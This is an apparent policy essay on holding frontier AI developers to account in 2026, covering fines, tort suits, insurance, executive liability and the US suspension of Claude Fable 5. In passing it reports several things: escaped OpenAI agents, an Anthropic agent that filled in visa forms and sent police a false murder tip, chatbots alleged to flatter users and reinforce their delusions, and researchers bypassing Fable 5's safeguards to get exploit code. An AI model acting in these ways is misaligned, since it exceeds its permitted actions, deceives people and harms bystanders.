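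The percentage applies to turnover in "the preceding financial year". If that means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, the most Anthropic could owe in 2026 is about $138 million. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, a fine of that size deters only breaches worth less than about $34 million. For a decision in 2027, the ceiling would be roughly $1.5 billion if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matched the third quarter's. Deterring a $500 million breach would take a $2 billion fine. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A full year at that rate would raise the ceiling to $2.4 billion, enough to deter a breach of that size.

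So the European cap is weakest against a firm that is growing very fast. It is much higher for a model developer inside an established company, because the percentage applies to the whole group's turnover, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its cap is above $12 billion.

The American fines are far smaller. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces the penalty clause of SB 53, which applies when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so it would take 2,000 violations to reach $2 billion. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same four failures for New York. Both laws define a large developer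 as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Both states had considered higher figures. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest" and wrote that the governor had pressed for the reduction. The earlier $30 million maximum would have equalled about four hours of Anthropic's recent revenue.

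Low fines make some sense in laws that mostly require paperwork, because a missing document may have harmed nobody. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow a framework that it writes itself, so a heavier fine for breaking the framework would give the developer more reason to promise little. Legislators could avoid this by writing the minimum standards themselves and reserving heavy fines for breaches of those standards.

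Illinois's outside audits, which will be annual according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, should also make breaches more likely to be detected. But the state laws may not last in their present form. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

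### A complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments shows how little a breach of SB 53 might cost. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework the law requires. OpenAI said it would place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

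OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy that it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had made most pressing.

If the Midas Project is right and a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, the twelve violations would raise the maximum to $12 million. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and he does not appear to have done so.

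No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by November 2026 either. A year without fines is less worrying now than it would be in 2028, because regulators have had little time to act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Commission could not fine model developers until August, and New York's law is not yet in force.

### What an injured person must prove

The injured person decides whether to sue for damages, so a claim does not depend on an official's willingness to act. Damages have no fixed ceiling in most cases, because the court tries to measure the harm. How hard it is to win depends on the legal rule.

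| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty when suing an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm | Showing what a careful developer would have done |
| Product liability | The product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, which caused the harm | Showing that the model is a product and was defective |
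| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The developer's activity caused the harm | Showing that the model was the cause |

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would prevent $20 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent under this formula. But the claimant has to identify the test and estimate its effect, and the developer has most of the evidence.

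Product liability concerns the product a firm sold rather than the firm's behaviour. When a claim is about design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Courts have long disagreed over whether software counts as a product, but the EU has settled the question for its members. Its revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets a court presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence.

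Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, even if they were careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of someone who keeps a tiger and must compensate anyone it hurts, however good the cage was. American courts also apply strict liability to blasting with explosives, and some lawyers want them to apply it to the most advanced AI models.

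Strict liability gives even careful firms a reason to do less of a risky activity, an advantage the economist and lawyer Steven Shavell identified in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no such reason. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. If a carefully tested model would earn its developer $50 million but be expected to do $80 million of damage to strangers, the developer would release it under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

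None of these rules covers every loss. American courts often reject negligence and product claims from people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. This could exclude many victims of an attack that closes banks or cuts off the internet.

### The suits over chatbots

Most of the prominent injury suits so far concern conversations with chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and its parent, Alphabet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her suit alleged that he felt he was in love with a chatbot, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

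In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to dismiss the case on the ground that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In early 2026 Character.ai and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. Settlements can help families sooner than a trial, but no court decides whether the design was defective, so later claimants have to argue the point again.

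OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the chatbot. Seven more suits followed in California that November, alleging negligence, wrongful death and product defects, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut then sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

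The defendants are likely to contest causation in all of these cases. A person who dies by suicide may have been ill for years, and courts have traditionally treated suicide or a third person's crime as breaking the chain of responsibility. But the families have unusually detailed evidence, because the chat logs record the model's messages and when they were sent. Cases about conversations may therefore be easier to prove than cases about an anonymous cyberattack, even though the attack could do much more damage.

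### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have also gone to court, mostly under consumer laws much older than SB 53. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) counted "at least eight" states. Some reports count nine, probably because they include Florida, which had filed a similar suit in June.

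The eight states say that OpenAI misled people about the safety of ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped some users plan violence, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. OpenAI answered that no system is perfect, that it had introduced protections for young users and that it would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

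Consumer laws could cost OpenAI more than the new frontier laws. Iowa's allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, and Arizona's allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation. These sums are lower than SB 53's $1 million, but a firm with millions of users can commit many violations if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. At $10,000 each, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion.

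The states are also seeking damages and the profits that OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Recovering profits sets the penalty F equal to the gain G, so by Becker's condition it deters only if enforcement is certain. Adding civil penalties raises F above G, which makes up part of the shortfall when enforcement is uncertain.

The public nuisance claims are less secure. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not extend public nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products. But states can win large concessions without a final judgment. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states, agreeing to restrict their marketing and to pay about $206 billion over 25 years.

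The states also make a more unusual demand, for an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This demand is only loosely connected to what ChatGPT told teenagers. A judge who granted it would have to decide what alignment means and how to test for it, which no legislature has done.

### When the developer cannot pay

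A court cannot collect more than a defendant has, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article of that name. If a firm causes more harm than it can pay for, the people it injures are not fully compensated. A firm that could cause that much harm also takes too little care to prevent it, because it ignores any harm beyond what it stands to lose.

Suppose a developer's model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, but its owners can lose at most $100 billion. A $200 million safeguard would reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would save the public $1 billion on average, far more than the safeguard costs. But it would save the owners only $100 million on average, so they do better without it. Moving from negligence to strict liability would not change their calculation.

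Character.ai is a small-scale example. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company put its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Фалира стартъп за ИИ, оценяван на милиард долара*. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property.

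An American bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against the company and ranks people with unpaid claims behind secured lenders. Families who had not settled may therefore recover little from Character.ai. Some of the suits also named Google, which could pay. The company also blamed the cost of running its service, so the filing does not show that lawsuits alone ruined it.

Anthropic is in a much stronger financial position, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. It could easily pay for a $1 billion disaster, the threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But it has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and if it failed, its suppliers would compete with victims for its money.

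The company's owners could lose the value of their shares as well as the company's cash. At the offer price, the outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and a disaster that ruined the company would wipe that out. High valuations therefore strengthen deterrence. They do much less to compensate victims, because the shares would probably collapse on news of the disaster and victims could collect only what was left.

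### Compulsory insurance

Legislators can reduce the judgment-proof problem by making a dangerous firm hold enough insurance or assets to cover the harm it might do. Many countries require this of car drivers. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover the worst. But if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same, and insurance may then make a firm less careful because the insurer bears the loss.

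The largest risks may also be too big for the insurance market. Dina notes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Insurers have few past accidents to base premiums on, and several developers could suffer the same failure at once.

The United States faced this difficulty with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires each reactor operator to buy the private insurance available for its own site. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator must contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A pool of AI developers might have the same effect. However, the act also caps the industry's liability at that total, so victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond it. Critics regard the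 cap as a subsidy because it spares operators the cost of insuring against the worst accidents.

### Punishing near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer or pool to cover, and the very worst might leave no working court in which to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for such risks while they are still able to. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

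Becker's calculation applies again here. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident with $100 million of damage. If the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, the developer's expected punitive payment is $100 million, which equals the expected harm to others from the disaster.

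Such an award would be a hundred times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil's would apply to developers who had shown neither. His scheme would therefore probably need new legislation, and even that would face a constitutional challenge.

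Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened is even harder. If the true figure in the example were 1 in 10,000, the award should be $100 billion, and if it were 1 in a million, only $1 billion. AI experts' estimates differ by more than that, and a jury would have to choose between them. Weil can reply that ordinary damages implicitly treat this risk as zero, which hardly any of the experts would defend. Even so, the wide range of possible awards would make it hard for a developer to know how much care the law requires.

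The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for such treatment, because the danger it revealed was greater than the damage it did. But a court can't award anything unless somebody sues, and a company with modest losses may prefer to stay on good terms with a large developer.

### The dispute over strict liability

The incidents of 2026 made strict liability a serious proposal in the United States. On 30 September, several senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability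 is fair because the companies hope for vast revenues from AI, so they should carry the risk instead of leaving it with society.

Kahn mentions the objections that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses.

Strict liability might not work, partly because developers may be unable to pay the damages they owe (the judgment-proof problem). Claimants must also still prove causation, which may be impossible when nobody can trace an agent to its developer. It would have the least effect on developers abroad, whose assets an American or European court may be unable to reach.

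Open-source developers let anyone download and alter a model, usually for free. If they had to pay for harm that others later caused with it, many would stop publishing, and smaller firms and universities would depend more on a few large companies. Whether this counts against liability depends on how dangerous the models are. Open-source release is riskier in one respect, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward. A legislature could limit strict liability to models above some level of capability, which would exempt most open-source work.

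Making a developer pay for its customers' accidents could hurt those customers' businesses, because the developer will want to control how they use the model. Instead of selling a model to a company that offers medical advice, it might offer the advice itself and keep both the control and the profit. This would concentrate the industry further, but it might also make the advice safer if the developer knows the model's weaknesses better than its customers do. Another option is to let the developer recover part of the damages from a careless customer.

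Developers can also object that they capture only part of the good their models do. If a hospital uses a model to find a better treatment, the hospital and its patients keep most of the benefit. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but earns only a fraction of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Drug companies and many others face the same problem, and legislators could use a subsidy to make up the difference. But subsidies reward developers without regard to safety, so they are unlikely to appeal to many people who worry about AI risk.

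Governments can make developers repair some harm without going to court. In October an Anthropic agent was found to have tried to fill in American visa applications and to have sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents and help the affected organisations repair any damage. Like strict liability, this duty to help does not depend on proof of carelessness. But the order does not by itself give an injured organisation the right to sue, and the next administration can drop it.

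### The firm or its executives

Fines and damages fall on the company, though people inside it made the decision. In *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981), the legal scholar John Coffee explained that such penalties can fail to deter because of a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to make up for a low chance of detection exceeds what the firm can pay. A fine heavy enough to deter may also hurt employees, creditors and customers who had no part in the offence, and judges who foresee this tend to impose smaller fines.

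Coffee proposed fining a company in shares instead of cash. The company would issue new shares to a fund for victims, which could sell them later. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but it would keep the cash it needs to pay staff and make its products safer. A fine of 1 per cent of Anthropic's shares would have been worth about $11 billion at the offer price, far more than any statutory fine it faces. Managers would lose wealth too, since much of it is in shares, but the fine would not reduce their control. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single special share, which new ordinary shares would not dilute.

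Even a large fine on the company may not change what an executive does. Someone who expects a bonus for an early release, and expects to leave before any trouble starts, gains personally while shareholders bear the risk. Penalising that person directly makes them bear the risk too. Prison can deter even people whose company would pay their fines.

American law already allows this in some industries. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat infestation in one of its warehouses. He had not caused the infestation, but he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined only $250. Executives who knowingly sell dangerous goods can receive much harsher sentences. In 2015, a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former head of the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison for shipping food he knew was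 contaminated with salmonella. The outbreak was linked to nine deaths.

Claims of personal liability for harm from AI are still mostly allegations. SB 53's fines apply only to developers. The Connecticut suit names Sam Altman as a defendant, and so does Florida's, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Before suing, Florida's attorney general began a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies any connection.

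Convicting an executive of a serious crime usually requires proof of what he knew or intended, which is difficult in a large company because of the problem of many hands, as OpenAI's missed warnings suggest. Criminal liability based on knowledge alone would also give executives a reason not to ask about problems. The rule in *Park* avoids this by basing liability on who had the power to prevent the harm, but it sometimes punishes people who did nothing obviously wrong. Many would find that unacceptable if the penalty were prison.

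Companies can also undo a financial penalty on an executive. They commonly buy insurance for their directors and officers and agree to cover their legal costs, and Delaware law allows them to pay many civil judgments for executives who acted in good faith. Cancelling a bonus or taking back shares is harder to reverse. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on misstated accounts, even if the executive was not at fault. A similar rule for safety could require a developer to recover a bonus tied to a model's release if the developer's safety claims about the model proved false.

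## Blocking releases and access to markets

A fine or damages cost a developer money but leave its model on sale. A government can also keep the model off the market, either through a check before release or through a sanction after a breach. Sometimes a government withdraws a product only because the product has turned out to be dangerous. This costs the firm as much as a sanction would, although nobody has judged its conduct.

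### The ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described how regulators can combine mild and severe sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up only if the firm will not cooperate, through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

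The harshest sanction a regulator can impose affects whether developers comply with its requests. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to fix a safety fault at a cost of $50 million. If the worst penalty for refusing is a $1 million fine, it is cheaper to refuse. Now suppose the regulator could suspend the model, which would cost the developer $1 billion, and the developer puts the chance of this at one in ten. Refusing would cost $100 million on average, so the developer fixes the fault and the regulator doesn't have to suspend the model. But if the developer thinks the chance is only one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10 million and it will refuse.

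A regulator that can only close a firm or do nothing will usually do nothing, because closure is out of proportion to most offences, and firms know this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore also cared about the sanctions in the middle of the ladder.

The ladder works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. It works less well when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A regulator could still punish the developer, but only a check before release could have kept the model out of circulation.

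### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a frontier model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that does not comply with the request risks a fine.

The Commission has wide discretion, since it may act where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, though EU law requires any measure to be proportionate. Just Security notes that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce the risk of cyberattacks, so the Commission and a developer could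 disagree about whether the developer had breached the Act.

The procedure gives the provider several chances to avoid a ban. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The provider normally has a right to be heard before the Commission takes any measure, unless the matter is too urgent. It can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

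The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026 and does not appear to have used Article 93 by early December. But a national regulator has used older law to force a chatbot off a European market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published conditions for its return. OpenAI restored the service four weeks after blocking it, with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

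Withdrawing the model in Europe would leave it on sale everywhere else. Article 93 would also do little about a model that a developer runs only inside its American offices, because the article concerns models on the European market.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no equivalent statute. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity. Several agencies were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

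Developers of these models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They could also work with the government to choose those partners. All of this was voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

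Critics thought the order was too weak. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, objected that companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

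### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced a frontier model off the market by other means. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had extra software to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability it had found. According to Capacity, the government tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the models.

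On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

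The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case. He said that the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it had tested, including its older and smaller ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in the results of those tests, but the government has not published evidence against them.

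Lutnick relied on export law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had yet used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises several doubts about this authority. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a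 bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal basis plausible. Instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, in which case sending them to a foreign user would be an export. This reasoning would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking the whole model.

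A customer sued on 23 June, but no court appears to have decided the question before the government lifted the controls a week later. Companies also have less protection than in most disputes with an agency, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual statutory procedure for judicial review.

The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 approved companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also stops harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

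The letter got Anthropic to fix within three weeks a fault it had at first declined to treat as urgent. But it was a poor way to hold the company accountable, because nobody had published a standard for how well a model must resist such attacks, the two sides never agreed on the facts, and the department's right to act was doubtful. The suspension was closer to an emergency recall, but Sacks defended it partly by blaming Anthropic for putting its product before safety. The Pentagon's separate dispute with the company made it harder to believe that the government was judging only the model.

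### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now controls the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. The centre, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, cites several events as evidence. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". In July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios described as a green light for a broad launch. In August it reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order required, but did not publish it.

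The centre thinks the word "voluntary" means little when companies have seen what happened to one that refused. It also fears that a president could show favouritism by secretly letting his own party use a new model before an election, or by holding back a model that competes with a company in which his family has invested. The centre does not claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

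The administration describes its policy as cooperation. JURIST reports that the White House said it works "hand-in-hand with American industry," in contrast to what it called a top-down approach under President Joe Biden. On this account, the Commerce Department used existing law against a specific danger and withdrew the controls after re-examining the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and OpenAI simply agreed to a request.

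But Lutnick himself said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In June and July, two leading developers could sell their newest models widely only after officials agreed. The centre's description fits these cases better than the order's assurance that there would be no preclearance, though two cases in one summer do not amount to a permanent system.

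An ordinary licence would have protected the companies better, because they would have known the criteria and could usually have appealed against a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael from the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, they are to assess the risks of AI and recommend ways to strengthen the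 government's response under its existing powers.

The Force made its first demand within a week, telling all developers to disclose and repair incidents like Anthropic's visa applications. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

Its leaders then warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and began a 120-day review, which should end in mid-February 2027. Michael is to build the reporting system. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

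Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat" and rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its maker. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of models that break into websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said the government should not hold developers back.

The Force is also following up on the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. It met them on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but missing these dates would not be illegal.

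Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder helps to compare the American and European arrangements.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue with the AI Office | Talks with the Force about the voluntary accord |
| Formal demand | Requests for documents, access or corrective measures | The Force's demand for incident reports |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
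| Loss of market | Restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | Export controls, as in June 2026 |

In the EU, the Commission controls every enforcement step and can move from one to the next. In the United States, the Force makes demands, California's attorney general sues for fines, and the Commerce Department controls exports. A developer that ignores the Force cannot tell whether it will go unpunished or lose its newest model. Some will comply to be safe, but others may bet that the government will not impose such a severe penalty over a late report.

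### Chips and cloud computing

Governments can also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers. Just Security calls computing power the most promising lever, because frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips from a few firms. It suggests that governments license the largest training runs and let developers use the necessary computing power only after a risk assessment.

Chips are easier to control than models. The R Street Institute points out that inspectors can track goods by serial number and visit the places that store them, whereas a customer of a cloud-based model needs little more than an account. But no single government controls the chip supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States claims authority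 over many foreign goods made with American technology, but it depends on its allies' cooperation.

Some cloud providers have a financial stake in the developers they supply. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. If a government ordered one of them to cut off a developer, the provider would lose a large customer and might damage its own investment. Google also develops its own frontier models on chips it designs, so it has no outside cloud provider to cut it off. Commercial ties do not always keep a supplier quiet, though, since Amazon's research led to the action against Fable.

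Stopping a developer's supply of chips slows its future work but leaves its current models running. Cutting off its cloud service could stop those models within hours, including the harmless ones.

Developers could evade such controls by buying chips through intermediaries or renting computers in countries with looser rules. Better training methods also let them reach a given level of capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit gradually becomes less useful. According to Just Security, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks controls on chips can provide extra time but not a lasting solution.

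### Why a government may not use its strongest sanction

A government that bans a model also loses the use of it. Three days after signing the June order, Trump directed officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Mythos 5 was also a tool for finding security flaws before attackers did, so a long ban would have hurt the defenders the government wanted to help.

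Rivalry with China is another reason to hesitate to block a release. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). If officials believe that any delay helps China, they will suspend an American model only when it seems more dangerous than falling behind. Developers know this and can use it to argue against any restriction.

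Bans also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. Hospitals or software companies that have built their work around a model may need weeks to replace it. Foreign customers also have to worry about a government other than their own cutting off their service. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the June suspension showed allies they could lose access overnight, and that this may lead them to build their own models or rely on open ones, including Chinese models. The American government would then have less influence over the models those countries use.

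Banks have benefited from similar fears. In 2012 American prosecutors settled with HSBC over money laundering instead of prosecuting it. A congressional report later found that senior officials had worried about how a prosecution would affect the financial system. If convicted, the bank could have lost its licence to operate in the United States.

Yet the administration did act quickly against Anthropic. Few customers depended on Fable because it had been on sale for only three days, and those who did could go back to Anthropic's older models or use a competitor's. Both sides also wanted a short dispute. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A developer therefore has good reason to fear a suspension of a few weeks soon after a release, but much less reason to fear a permanent ban on a model the economy relies on.

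### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have had to withdraw a product that much of the world depended on. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators did so a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March. It had certified the aircraft and delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

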